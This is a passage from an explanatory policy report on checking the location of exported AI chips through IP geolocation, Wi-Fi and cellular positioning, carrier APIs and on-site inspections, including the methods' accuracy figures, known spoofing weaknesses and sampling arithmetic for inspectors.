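When a server replies to a verifier over the internet, the reply comes from an IP address, the number that routers use to deliver data. The verifier can look up this address in an IP geolocation database, which lists a likely location for each address. Streaming services use these databases to decide which films a viewer may watch, and banks use them to spot suspicious logins. The lookup takes a fraction of a second and needs no antenna or change to the chip. But the database gives the location of a network connection, and the chip's holder chooses which connection the chip uses.

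### How vendors build the table

An IP address does not itself indicate a place. Regional registries hand out blocks of consecutive addresses to internet providers and other organizations, and they record who received each block. A registry record usually gives the organization's name and a country, which is enough for a first guess at a chip's location. That guess can easily be wrong, because a company that registered its addresses in the United States may use some of them in Singapore.

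Vendors improve the guess with other evidence. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) lists routing data, network operators' own location lists and latency measurements among the usual sources. Routing data shows which network is currently using a block of addresses. The vendor then gives every address in the block the same location.

*A Format for Self-Published IP Geolocation Feeds* (RFC 8805), by Kline, Duleba and colleagues, describes a common format for the operators' lists. An operator publishes a text file with one line per block of addresses. The line "192.0.2.128/25,PL,PL-MZ," places 128 addresses in a province of Poland. Such lists are useful when a network moves. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, uses the same addresses at each of its conferences and edits its list each time, so that websites don't treat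 people in Singapore, for example, as if they were in the previous host city.

However, an operator can edit the list without moving anything. Kline and colleagues recommend checking that the publisher controls the addresses, but leave each user of the list to decide how to check the locations. They also allow users to treat the entries as "a hint only".

Phone apps can also help locate an IP address. An app can report a phone's satellite position together with the IP address of its Wi-Fi network, and many such reports show roughly where the address is. This works for homes and offices, but it probably adds little for a server hall, where the AI servers and the staff's phones normally use different connections.

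Some vendors also measure latency. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) describes IPinfo's network of more than 1,300 servers in 170 countries, which send timed messages to other addresses. A location in IPinfo's database may therefore be based partly on latency. If it agrees with the verifier's own latency bound, the verifier shouldn't count the two as independent evidence. The vendor's measurement is also weaker than the verifier's, because the vendor times whatever device answers at the address and doesn't require a signature from the chip.

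### The address belongs to the gateway

Servers in a data center often have private addresses that work only inside the data center's network. A gateway sends their traffic to the internet under a public address, which thousands of chips may share. If each chip signs its replies, the verifier can still tell the chips apart. But the signature doesn't cover the public address, because the gateway adds it after the chip has signed. The verifier knows which chip signed the message and which gateway delivered it, but has to assume that the two are close together.

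A chip may be far from the location listed for its IP address even if nobody is cheating. A multinational company may send all its offices' internet traffic through one central firewall, so a chip in Vietnam can appear under an address in Singapore. Mobile carriers similarly route customers across whole regions through shared gateways. Some addresses are in use at several places at once, because large websites announce the same address from many data centers to shorten the path to their users, and no single location in a table can be right for these addresses.

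A chip on an isolated network has no public IP address to look up in a geolocation database. Measuring latency can't bound the location of such a chip either.

### How often the table is right

Researchers have long doubted the accuracy of these databases. In 2011, Poese and colleagues found median errors ranging from tens to hundreds of kilometers, and in 2017, Gharaibeh and colleagues examined how well the databases locate routers. Vendors now take many more measurements, so studies from 2026 are a better guide to current accuracy, though their results vary greatly depending on which addresses they test.

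*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton et al., 2026) checked four databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. Some of the observations came from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices whose hosts state where they are, and the rest came from schools with known coordinates. The databases assigned fewer than 1% of the observations to the wrong country. The median error was between 3 and 16 km on fixed networks and between 179 and 207 km on mobile networks, where those regional gateways probably caused part of the error.

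The results are worse in some of the places where chip smuggling is a concern. In Asia, 53–61% of the locations were more than 100 km off, compared with 9–20% in Europe. Nabi and colleagues think that most of the Asian errors put an address in the wrong part of the right country, so they would matter more for confirming a city than for showing that a chip is outside China. MaxMind's free database includes an accuracy radius for each entry, but 51% of the observations lay outside it. A verifier therefore can't treat the radius as a guaranteed limit the way it can a latency bound.

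These figures may overstate the databases' accuracy, because the positions of RIPE Atlas devices are public and a vendor could copy them. The devices and schools also use ordinary internet connections, whereas AI chips are in data centers.

Leung and Gasser tested addresses that are closer to the case of AI chips. They collected 4,487 "looking glass" servers, which hosting companies and other network operators run so that anyone can test the speed of their networks. They dropped the servers whose advertised location conflicted with latency measurements and compared the rest with the databases of September 2026. The results for the vendors' paid databases, or the only version tested in the case of IP2Location, were as follows for IPv4, the older and still very common type of address:

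| Vendor | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| IPinfo | 95.7% | 78.3% |
| DB-IP | 64.7% | 30.4% |
| MaxMind | 58.7% | 16.0% |
| IP2Location | 56.3% | 27.4% |

Three of the four vendors therefore got the country wrong for more than a third of the servers. A likely reason is that hosting companies buy, lease and move blocks of addresses across borders, while a home internet provider usually serves one country and keeps its addresses there.

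IPinfo's lead needs some caution because Leung and Gasser work there and used the company's own measurements to decide which servers to keep, which favors a database that draws on the same measurements. But the filter removed only 56 IPv4 addresses and left about 2,750, so it can't account for a gap of more than 30 percentage points. The sample also lacks servers in China, which matters more for export controls because the results don't show how often a database would place a Chinese data center in a permitted country.

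IPv6, the newer type of address, seems to be harder to locate. IPinfo's share of correct countries on the looking glass servers fell to 68.8% for IPv6. Marques and Gasser, who also work at IPinfo, found a similar decline with a different test. They used public latency measurements from RIPE Atlas to check whether each database's locations were physically possible. On June 30, 2026, the measurements were compatible with 94–99% of the country entries for IPv4 and 81–89% for IPv6. This test can prove an entry wrong but not right, because a slow reply is compatible with a very large area.

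### Errors come in groups

An average error rate can mislead a verifier when many chips share an address. Suppose that 100,000 chips are all where they should be and reach the internet through 200 public addresses, with 500 chips behind each. The verifier flags every chip whose address the database places outside the chip's declared country. If the database assigns 2% of addresses to the wrong country, then on average

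200 × 0.02 = 4 addresses are wrong, and 4 × 500 = 2,000 chips raise a false alarm.

The average number of false alarms would also be 2,000 if every chip had its own address, but the actual number would vary much less. With 100,000 separate addresses and independent errors, it would usually be between 1,900 and 2,100. With 200 shared addresses, there is about a 2% chance of no false alarms and a 5% chance of 4,000 or more.

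Real errors are probably even more clustered than this. The database gives one location to a whole block of addresses, so a single bad entry may cover several of a company's gateways. Nabi and colleagues found that wrong-country errors were concentrated in particular blocks. In one case, two of the databases each placed 167 observations from Fiji in the United States, all from satellite connections.

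Clustering makes false alarms easier to clear up. The verifier needs to investigate only four addresses rather than 2,000 chips, and one inquiry to a data center may resolve the alarm for all 500 chips there. Repeating a lookup doesn't help, however, because the same table returns the same mistake each time. A verifier that times a chip's replies, by contrast, can take twenty readings and keep the fastest.

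An error in the other direction could hide an entire site. If the database places one Chinese gateway in Singapore, all 500 chips behind it pass the test.

### When the operator supplies a false country

Commercial virtual private network (VPN) services benefit from wrong location entries for their servers. They send a customer's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites receive the server's address instead of the customer's. The services compete on how many countries they offer, and it is cheaper to label a server in Miami as Bahamian than to run one in the Bahamas.

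Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, tested 2,269 servers that seven VPN services claimed to have in 222 countries and territories. They connected through each server to computers at known locations and timed the replies to work out where the server could be. They counted a claim as false if no part of that region lay in the advertised country. The claim was false for 638 servers, uncertain for 642 and credible for 989. Of the servers with false claims, 401 were on a different continent from the advertised country.

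Five geolocation databases agreed with the countries that VPN services advertised for their servers more often than Weinberg and colleagues' measurements did. For one service, the measurements supported at most 42% of the claims, but three of the databases agreed with 99% of them. The researchers suspected, without hard evidence, that the VPN services had influenced the databases.

More recent tests had similar results. *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?* (Dowling, Martins and Donnini, updated April 2026) examined about 150,000 addresses from 20 VPN services and found that 17 of the services sent some traffic out through a country other than the one they claimed. Dowling and colleagues work for IPinfo, which sells a database of IP locations. Its rivals' databases put roughly 8,000 of the addresses, or about 5%, in the wrong country. IPinfo has a commercial interest in finding such errors,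 but some of the evidence is hard to explain in any other way. One server that was supposed to be in the Bahamas replied to a machine in Miami in 0.15 milliseconds, which puts it within about 15 km of that machine.

*Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido, 2026) reports a smaller check from outside the industry, made in spring 2025 with 221 VPN addresses in 14 countries where servers are fairly easy to rent. IPinfo's database contradicted the advertised country for 24 of the addresses. Another 24 failed a latency test, but the test was strict enough that a server in the advertised country could have failed it too.

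The holder of diverted chips could use the same trick. If a company controls its own block of addresses, it can move the block to Shanghai and publish a list that places it in Singapore. Some vendors check for this. IPinfo's *IP Geolocation and Geofeeds* explains that IPinfo verifies operators' lists because fraud "exists at scale". But a vendor that relies on registry records and operators' lists may copy the false entry.

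### A proxy defeats even a correct table

Most holders could mislead the verifier without corrupting a database, by relaying the chip's traffic through a proxy, a server in the country where the chip is supposed to be. If a chip in Shanghai answers through a proxy in Singapore, the verifier looks up the proxy's address and correctly learns that the proxy is in Singapore. A more accurate database would not help, because the entry for that address is already right.

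*Internet Location Verification* (Abdou, 2015) cites research showing that a VPN is enough to evade many of the major IP geolocation databases. A smuggler could run one on a small rented server, which typically costs less than $20 a month. One server would be enough for many chips, since location checks involve only short messages. Setting this up takes ordinary network skills and no special equipment, so it is even easier than spoofing a satellite receiver.

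Vendors also sell lists of known VPN and proxy addresses, but these are less useful for checking AI chips than for checking home users. A streaming service can be suspicious of any viewer who connects from a data center, but AI chips are supposed to be in data centers, so traffic relayed through a rented server in a Singapore data center looks normal. The chips' holder could also leave a small computer at the site where the chips were first installed and relay traffic through it to keep the original address.

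The verifier can detect some proxies by timing two replies, one from the public IP address and one signed by the chip. If the address replies in 2 milliseconds and the chip takes 70, the chip may be far from the machine at that address. A slow server could cause the same gap, so the gap is only a reason to investigate further. This test depends on timing, and a verifier who can time the chip's signed replies can calculate the chip's maximum distance without looking up the IP address in a database.

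### Catching careless holders

IP lookup is useful mainly because it costs almost nothing and some holders will not bother to evade it. Several vendors offer free databases, and in Leung and Gasser's test MaxMind's paid version was no better than its free one at identifying the country. The method also works on chips already sold, as long as some software on the server contacts the verifier over the internet. Any program that reports to a chipmaker, such as Nvidia's monitoring software, already reveals the IP address the report arrives from. A chipmaker that keeps its connection records could also search them for chips that moved months ago.

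The final user in China may be careless, because they have less to fear from US law than the distributor does and may not know what the distributor promised. They might install the chips and let the software connect through an ordinary Chinese IP address. This would become less likely if the verifier penalized holders for using such addresses, for example by withholding software updates. Users would then have a reason to rent a proxy, and word would probably spread quickly.

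If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, an IP address that maps to China is useful evidence that the chip is in China, because its holder has little reason to fake a forbidden location. The result may still come from a database error or a company's central gateway, so the verifier should check before accusing anyone. An address that maps to Malaysia proves very little, because a smuggler could produce one with a proxy.

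Companies already use location checks to comply with other national security rules. The US Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions recommends that financial companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), published by GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, cites this recommendation to argue that location checks can also support export controls on chips.

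GeoComply has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells location checks and would probably gain from a law that required them. The comparison with banking is also imperfect, because a bank can refuse a transaction when a customer's location looks wrong, but a verifier may have no way to disable a chip that a smuggler already has. For AI chips, GeoComply recommends latency measurements rather than IP lookup.

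## Can mobile networks or nearby Wi-Fi locate a chip?

A phone can usually find its position indoors, where satellite signals are too weak, by detecting Wi-Fi access points and mobile-phone towers. These transmitters are much closer than satellites, so their signals are more likely to reach a server hall. The signals a radio receives also depend on where it is, whereas an IP address depends on how the chip's holder routes the traffic. The main obstacle is that AI chips have no radio, so the verifier would need a separate device beside the chip.

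### How Wi-Fi positioning works

Every Wi-Fi access point broadcasts an identifier, which is normally a unique number. A device records the identifiers it detects and the strength of each signal, then sends the list to a database of access points with known positions. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (Rye and Levin, 2024) describes the two best-known databases. Google's calculates the device's position and needs at least two access points to do so. Apple's returns the positions of the access points, and the device calculates its own position from them.

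Phones supply the data by periodically reporting their position, determined from satellites or towers, along with the access points they detect. In Rye and Levin's laboratory test, a new access point took about a week to appear in Apple's database, and one they switched off took about a week to disappear. Mike Borza of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that mapping every fixed transmitter would be very expensive and that Google's map of Wi-Fi hotspots was "quite obsolete". Cost seems a weaker objection now that phones update the maps during ordinary use.

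A Wi-Fi signal rarely carries much more than 100 meters, so detecting even one access point at a known location narrows down a device's position considerably. In a city, detecting several typically locates a phone to within about 20 to 40 meters, which is enough to identify a large building.

Apple's database of Wi-Fi access points covers most of the inhabited world. Rye and Levin measured its reach by sending 1.12 billion guessed identifiers from a single location in the United States. Only 0.25% matched an entry, but with each match Apple's service also returned up to 400 nearby access points, so the researchers collected the positions of 491 million. After a year of further queries, they had more than two billion.

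Mainland China was the major exception, with only a few thousand access points. Rye and Levin suspect that Chinese laws restricting the collection of geographic data are the cause, and they think a user inside China might get more complete results. A diverted chip in Shanghai could therefore accurately report every access point around it, and a verifier in Washington might still be unable to locate it. The verifier could treat the missing position as suspicious, but a chip in an isolated data center in Malaysia could produce the same result.

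Coverage inside data centers is probably poor everywhere. Many large ones are on industrial land, far from the homes and shops whose access points fill the databases. The walls and racks that block satellite signals also weaken Wi-Fi, and some operators ban wireless equipment from the server halls. An operator could install an access point for this, but the chips' holder would then control it and could ship it along with the chips. Brass and Aarne's IAPS paper rejects short-range radio tags for a related reason: someone would first have to put trusted equipment next to the chips in every data center.

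### Access points are easy to imitate

According to Rye and Levin, neither Apple's database nor Google's requires a device to prove that it can detect the access points it lists. Apple's service even answered requests that combined access points on two continents and came from a computer on a third. A holder who controls the server's software could therefore submit a list of access points in another country without using a radio.

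The verifier could require a tamper-resistant Wi-Fi receiver to sign the list of access points it detects, which would stop the holder from editing the list. But the receiver cannot verify that a broadcast is genuine, because location databases recognize access points only by their identifiers, which anyone can copy.

*iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing* (Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments from 2009 that faked a device's Wi-Fi location. The researchers used laptops to imitate four access points in New York, and an iPod in Europe showed its position as New York. This failed at first near genuine access points, because the iPod could not reconcile signals from two continents, but it worked once the researchers used software-controlled radios to block the genuine signals. They concluded that Wi-Fi location systems were unfit for security-critical uses unless modified.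 Later researchers, whose work Rye and Levin summarize, fooled Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's location services in a similar way.

The equipment has since become simpler. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, jammed the satellite signals and used a consumer Wi-Fi router, which typically costs about $100, to control the locations that Android and Apple phones reported. Neither type of phone warned its user that it was relying on network signals alone.

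Comparing Wi-Fi with another source of location helps only if the holder cannot fake both. In the experiments by Tippenhauer and colleagues, an iPhone also estimated its position from mobile towers and ignored the false Wi-Fi position when the two were too far apart. The researchers could still move its apparent position by about 1 km, which might hide a transfer to another data center in the same city but not a shipment to China. They noted that an attacker could also jam or imitate the towers, but they did not test this. Liu and Papadimitratos later moved a phone's apparent position from Europe to Hong Kong by faking satellite signals, Wi-Fi signals and its internet location together.

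Liu and Papadimitratos also propose a defense. Their software calculates many positions, each from a different subset of the available signals, and checks whether they agree with each other and with the phone's motion sensors. In their tests, it detected attacks within 5 seconds. The method assumes that an attacker can almost never block every genuine signal, so some subsets contain no fake ones. That assumption is reasonable for a phone on a street, but the holder of an AI chip can put the receiver in a shielded room and choose every signal that reaches it.

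### Who makes the measurement?

Mobile networks divide a country into cells, each served by a particular antenna and identified by a number. A device can report the cells it detects, and the verifier can look them up in a database, much as with Wi-Fi. GSMA's *MIoT Location in Roaming* (2021), a paper from the mobile carriers' trade association, describes the accuracy of this method as low and notes that it depends on an outside database for the cells' coordinates. The method has the same security problem as a list of Wi-Fi access points, because the holder may alter the report or, as Liu and Papadimitratos note, transmit imitation tower signals to the device.

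The carrier can instead locate the device from its own network records. It must know which cell is serving each device in order to deliver data. The holder cannot change these records by editing a report on the server. Knowing the cell locates the device to within a few hundred meters in a dense city, but a rural cell may extend for 10 km or more.

The carrier can narrow this down with a quantity called the timing advance. Signals from near and distant devices have to reach the tower in step, so the network measures how late each device's signal arrives and instructs the device to transmit earlier by that amount. In 4G the instruction changes in steps of about 0.52 microseconds. This time covers the trip from the tower to the device and back, so one step corresponds to a distance of

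300,000 km/s × 0.52 µs ÷ 2 = 78 m

A device with a timing advance of 20 steps is therefore about 1.6 km from the tower. Its direction is much less certain because a typical antenna covers a third of a circle, so the device could be anywhere on an arc about 3.3 km long. Reflections off buildings can also lengthen the signal's path and make the device seem farther away.

Timing from several towers removes much of this uncertainty. If a device's signal reaches one tower a microsecond before it reaches another, the device is 300 meters closer to the first. All the points that fit this difference lie on a curve, and a third tower gives a second curve that crosses the first near the device. The result is usually accurate to between 50 and 200 meters, but is less accurate where few towers are in range. In a common 4G version, however, the device times the signals from the towers, so the carrier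 again relies on the device to report accurately. A verifier would prefer the version in which the towers do the timing.

Both timing methods measure delay, as a latency bound does. The tower acts like a landmark server a few kilometers away. Because the signal travels only through air, not through cables and routers, the distance can be measured in steps of 78 meters instead of hundreds of kilometers.

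The guarantee is weaker, though, because the device does not have to wait for an unpredictable number before it transmits. A mobile modem (the radio unit that connects a device to the network) knows the network's transmission schedule in advance, so a modified modem could transmit early and appear closer to the tower than it is. It would still have to be within radio range, which the 4G timing scheme limits to about 100 km. That is normally enough to tell whether a modem is in China or Malaysia.

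### Asking the carrier

Several carriers now sell location checks through CAMARA, an open-source project that defines standard interfaces to mobile networks. The customer names a device and draws a circle on the map, and the carrier checks whether the device is inside it. Orange's *Device Location Verification 1.0.0* lists four possible results:

- TRUE means that the network's whole estimated area for the device lies inside the circle.
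- FALSE means that the two areas do not overlap.
- PARTIAL means that they overlap in part, or that the estimate is larger than the circle. The carrier adds a percentage for the likelihood of a match.
- UNKNOWN means that the network cannot locate the device.

A verifier who drew a 200-meter circle around a data center in a rural cell would therefore get PARTIAL at best. With a 20 km circle, the answer could be TRUE, but that would not confirm that the chip is in the data center.

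The verifier can also set a maximum age for the information, and according to Orange, an age of zero requests a fresh calculation. This matters because the network may otherwise return an old location. GSMA's 2021 paper says that when a network can no longer reach a device, it provides the last known cell and the time since the last contact. If a modem loses contact during shipping, the verifier can still learn where it last connected. The modem would need its own battery to keep reporting in transit.

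Banks use these checks against fraud. GSMA's *Banco Daycoval Case Study* (2025) describes a Brazilian bank that asks applicants for permission to check whether their phone's location is consistent with the home address they gave. Someone verifying an AI chip's location would test a stated address in much the same way. But people tend to keep their phones with them, while a chip's owner can move the chip and leave its modem at the stated address.

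The carrier reports the location of a mobile subscription. *Device Location Verification*, Orange's guide to the interface, shows that the customer can identify the device by phone number, network identifier or IP address, none of which identifies an AI chip. The answer arrives as an ordinary web response over a secure connection, so the verifier can trace it to the carrier's server. The standard does not appear to require the carrier to sign the result, so an auditor who received a copy later might have to trust the verifier's records. A carrier could easily add a signature, but it would still cover only the subscription's location.

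Telefónica's *Location Verification API* (2025) claims that the check is not vulnerable to device impersonation or GPS emulation. Telefónica sells the service, but its GPS claim is sound because the network does not use the device's satellite position. The impersonation claim needs qualification, because someone could move the SIM card, which holds the subscription's secret key, to another modem. Telefónica suggests combining the location check with others, including one for device swaps. That would help against a moved SIM card, provided the modem reports its identity truthfully.

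### Roaming and trust in carriers

A verifier could avoid contracting with a carrier in every country by buying all its SIM cards from one carrier, say in Germany, and letting the modems roam. A modem in Malaysia would then connect through a Malaysian network, which needs the German carrier to authenticate the modem. The *CATA International Report* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes this confirmation by the home network as a condition of access. The German carrier therefore learns which foreign network the modem is using, and so which country it is in.

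Carriers already sell data on which country a device is in. Deutsche Telekom's *Roaming* describes a service that gives the country and a timestamp, and GSMA's *Territory restrictions for content* (2023) proposes using roaming data to enforce media licensing agreements. For export controls, the same data could help test whether a modem is outside a forbidden country. The test would be unreliable mainly near borders. For example, a modem in the Chinese town of Dongxing might connect to a tower across the river in Vietnam and appear to be outside China.

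A roaming connection is less useful for confirming that a chip is in a particular building, because the foreign network holds the detailed measurements. GSMA's paper gives the example of a package with a mobile chip that crosses borders, and says that in 2021 foreign carriers were not making its location available to the home carrier. This may have improved since. Telefónica's *Device Roaming Status API* reports that 291 networks, which together have more than 80% of mobile connections, have joined Open Gateway, the carriers' program for shared interfaces. But a carrier that has joined may not offer the location check, or may not offer it for foreign SIM cards.

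Whether the verifier can trust a carrier depends on the country. A commercial carrier in Malaysia would gain little by lying for a smuggler and could lose its license, although an employee might take a bribe. A government that owns or licenses a carrier could order it to give false answers or forbid it to answer a foreign agency. China's three largest carriers are state-owned, so the verifier could place little trust in their answers in a dispute over smuggled chips. It would rarely need those answers, however, because if the modem appeared to be on a Chinese network, that would already be a reason to investigate.

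Outsiders may also interfere. The IAPS paper points out that attackers have long exploited SS7 and Diameter, the protocols carriers use to exchange information about roaming devices. But a smuggler usually wouldn't need to corrupt a carrier or its protocols, because he could separate the modem from the chips and the carrier would still report the modem's location accurately.

### The modem is not the chip

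An H100 has no Wi-Fi or mobile radio, and a software update cannot add one. Brass and Aarne expect this kind of positioning to typically require at least an extra antenna on the chip. As with a satellite receiver, a separate modem elsewhere in the server would be easier to fit.

Powering a cellular modem would be easy, since it uses a few watts at most and a server with eight AI chips can draw around 10 kilowatts. Reception is less certain. The low-power mobile standards NB-IoT and LTE-M can reach devices such as utility meters in basements, so they might work in some server halls. Elsewhere the data center would need a repeater or a cable to an antenna outside.

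Unlike a satellite receiver, a mobile modem cannot work through thousands of kilometers of fiber. The tower must receive the modem's signals within a narrow window of time, which limits the range to about 100 km. Light travels more slowly in fiber than radio waves do in air, so a simple fiber extension between the antenna and the modem would have to be shorter than about 67 km.

But the holder can avoid this limit by leaving the entire modem in Malaysia and connecting it to the chips in China over the internet. The modem would still be genuine, and the tower would time it correctly. If the verifier asked the chip to sign a message and send it through the modem, the chip could do so from Shanghai. As with an internet gateway, the signature would not show how far the chip was from the modem.

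Soldering the SIM card next to the chip would not show that the chip is near the modem either. Mobile networks usually allow several seconds for a SIM card to answer an authentication request, so the card can be far from the radio that uses it. Binding a modem to the chip would require the same kind of sealed, timed connection that a satellite receiver needs, unless the modem is hidden from the chip's holder, as in secret shipment trackers.

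### What a modem would cost and where it could help

Rough 2026 prices suggest that the extra hardware would be cheap:

| Item, for one server over five years | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Low-power mobile module | $10–20 |
| Antenna and short cable | $5–30 |
| SIM subscription at $1–2 a month | $60–120 |
| Weekly location check, assuming 10 cents each | $26 |
| Total | about $100–200 |

For a server with eight chips, this comes to about $13 to $25 per chip, or less than 0.1% of the server's price. A Wi-Fi module would cost a few dollars and need no subscription. Installation could easily cost more than the parts. If a hall with 1,000 servers needed a $50,000 repeater system, that would add $50 per server. The manufacturer would also need radio approval in each country where it sells the servers, and some customers would object to a second network connection that their firewall does not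 control. Measuring latency avoids these problems because it uses the server's existing connection.

The two methods are similarly precise in a city, usually to within tens to hundreds of meters. Where coverage is good, either could confirm a data center's address, which a latency bound normally cannot. A chip's holder can easily spoof Wi-Fi location with a $100 router or, if the list is unsigned, with no equipment. A carrier's own measurement is considerably stronger evidence of where a modem is, because faking it would take the carrier's help, an attack on its systems or a radio near the claimed location. However, the holder could detach the modem with a screwdriver and move the chips without it.

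A modem added to a server after its sale would show only where the modem is, and a holder who had already diverted the server would not let a technician install one. If the owner cooperates, a modem could still provide a useful alarm. Smugglers often move complete servers, and if they overlooked the modem, it would reveal the move as soon as it connected to a tower in another country. A smuggler who found the modem could plug it into another machine in the original building, and the carrier would continue to locate it at the declared address.

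## How much can an on-site inspection establish?

An inspector who opens a server and reads the number on a chip is checking the chip itself, not an antenna, internet gateway or mobile modem that could stay at the declared address after the chips have left. Inspections also work on chips that are switched off, boxed up or disconnected from the internet, which latency measurements cannot locate. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive, though their ratings are based on judgment rather than tests. An inspector still sees only what the holder shows on the day of the visit, and has to tell real chips from fakes.

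### How a visit runs

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. A visit before BIS grants a license is a pre-license check, and one after the goods arrive is a post-shipment verification. Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for AI chips that either BIS or an outside auditor could follow.

Before an on-site inspection, the holder sends the inspector the export license, a statement of who will use the chips and for what, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving records. If the license covers 10,000 chips but the receiving log shows 9,200, the inspector can ask about the difference before traveling. The holder also sends the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspector, and the inspector checks on arrival that these are the people present.

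Inspectors next count the servers. At eight chips to a server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, which two people could probably count in a few hours. The count would reveal empty racks but not an empty server case in a full rack.

The inspector picks a random sample of chips and compares their serial numbers with the list. Reading the label on a chip usually means shutting the server down and pulling it out. The data center's management software can display the numbers without this, but the holder controls that software.

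A correct label does not prove that the hardware behind it works, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm this by probing the equipment. A stronger but slower test is to have the running chip sign a message with its factory key.

Finally, the inspector photographs the equipment, with the time and place recorded in each image, and saves screenshots of the matching inventory entries. The written report lists the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies and the holder's explanations. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep these reports in a database and use them when a license comes up for renewal. The next inspector could then check whether a chip from last year's photographs is still in the same rack.

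### A count means little without a list

Suppose the inspector finds 9,500 working chips. Nothing in the building shows whether the holder should have 9,500, which would make this a good result, or 10,000, which would make it a serious problem.

BIS knows quantities and buyers from license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records add up shipments over time and do not show what is on site now. The number on site may be lower because chips fail and owners sell them legally. BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. The exception is Data Center Validated End Users, foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance, which must keep such logs and report twice a year.

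A list from the holder is easier to get, but a holder who has diverted 500 chips can leave them off, so the inspector needs to compare the list with the chipmaker's or server maker's sales records. BIS may soon have better records for some countries. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), a BIS rule announced in November 2026 adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Each license application gives BIS a quantity and a buyer to check.

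An inspector without a proper list can still notice a large mismatch. If a company is known to have bought tens of thousands of chips and its only data center has room for 2,000, something is probably wrong.

To find missing chips, the inspector has to pick serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips. An inspector who instead picks chips from the racks will never pick a missing one, but can check whether the site holds chips that belong somewhere else.

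### How many chips must the inspector check?

Checking all 10,000 chips would take weeks, but a random sample can detect a large diversion quickly. Let *N* be the number of chips on the list, *K* the number that are missing or replaced by replicas, and *n* the number the inspector checks. The probability that every check comes up clean is

*P* = (*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

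If 500 of 10,000 chips are gone, the first check has a 95% chance of landing on a genuine chip, and each later check has almost the same chance. *P*, the probability that all *n* checks land on genuine chips, is therefore close to 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 checks and 4.8% for 59, so 59 checks have a just over 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip.

Smaller diversions take far more work to find. The times below assume five minutes per chip, which is optimistic if the inspector has to open each server.

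| Chips missing or replaced, out of 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | about 5 hours |
| 100 | 294 | about 25 hours |
| 10 | about 2,590 | about 216 hours |
| 1 | 9,500 | about 790 hours |

(For 100 missing chips, the shortcut 0.99ⁿ gives 299. The exact figure is slightly lower because the inspector never checks the same chip twice.)

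A holder who takes only 1% of the chips will pass a 59-chip inspection about 55% of the time. At $30,000 per chip, the missing chips would still be worth $3 million.

The number of checks needed depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the site. If 5% of the chips are gone from a site with 100,000, about 59 checks are still enough. Inspecting a large data center therefore takes far fewer checks per chip than inspecting a small one.

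If 59 checks find no missing chips, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 500 are missing, but this does not mean there is a 95% chance that all the chips are there.

If the inspector recognizes only half of the replicas, each check has a 2.5% chance of exposing the fraud instead of 5%. The probability that n checks all miss the fraud is then about 0.975ⁿ, and the inspector needs about 119 checks.

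But this assumes that the inspector has a separate chance of spotting each replica, for instance because half of them are badly made. Replicas from a single workshop will probably all look alike, so the inspector may be able to recognize either all of them or none. If there is a 50% chance that the inspector can't tell that kind of replica from a real server, the inspection has at most a 50% chance of success, however many servers the inspector looks at. In that case, testing ten servers reliably is more useful than glancing at a thousand.

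### What the sampling takes for granted

The arithmetic holds only if the inspector chooses at random and the holder can't predict the choice. If the inspector sends the 59 serial numbers ahead, the holder can pass by having only those 59 chips on site. The inspector should therefore draw the sample on site. If the staff say a row is closed for maintenance, the inspector should count any selected chip in that row as unverified until someone shows it.

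The list must also be complete. Inspectors draw their sample from it, so even if they find every chip in the sample, they can't detect the loss of a chip the holder left off the list.

The assumption that chips don't move between inspections is the hardest to secure. A holder with two sites and enough chips for one could truck servers from the first to the second between visits, although they would also have to change the labels. Inspecting both sites on the same day would prevent this. A holder could also pass an inspection and start moving the chips out the next day. With annual inspections, this could go unnoticed for a year, and the chips might spend most of that time training models in China.

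Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors install security cameras after counting the declared chips, to show that the chips do not leave. The proposal is meant for treaties between rival states, where governments would have agreed to far more intrusion than a commercial buyer in Malaysia is likely to accept. They think such inspections could begin immediately because they require only access, not new technology.

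Inspectors also go only to places they know about. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a warning. Its early system relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Export control has an advantage here because each chip was sold to a known buyer. If the chip isn't where the buyer said it would be, the verifier has evidence of a violation without finding the data center that now has it.

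### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send AI servers to China. The charges describe in unusual detail an attempt to defeat on-site inspections. They remain allegations, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

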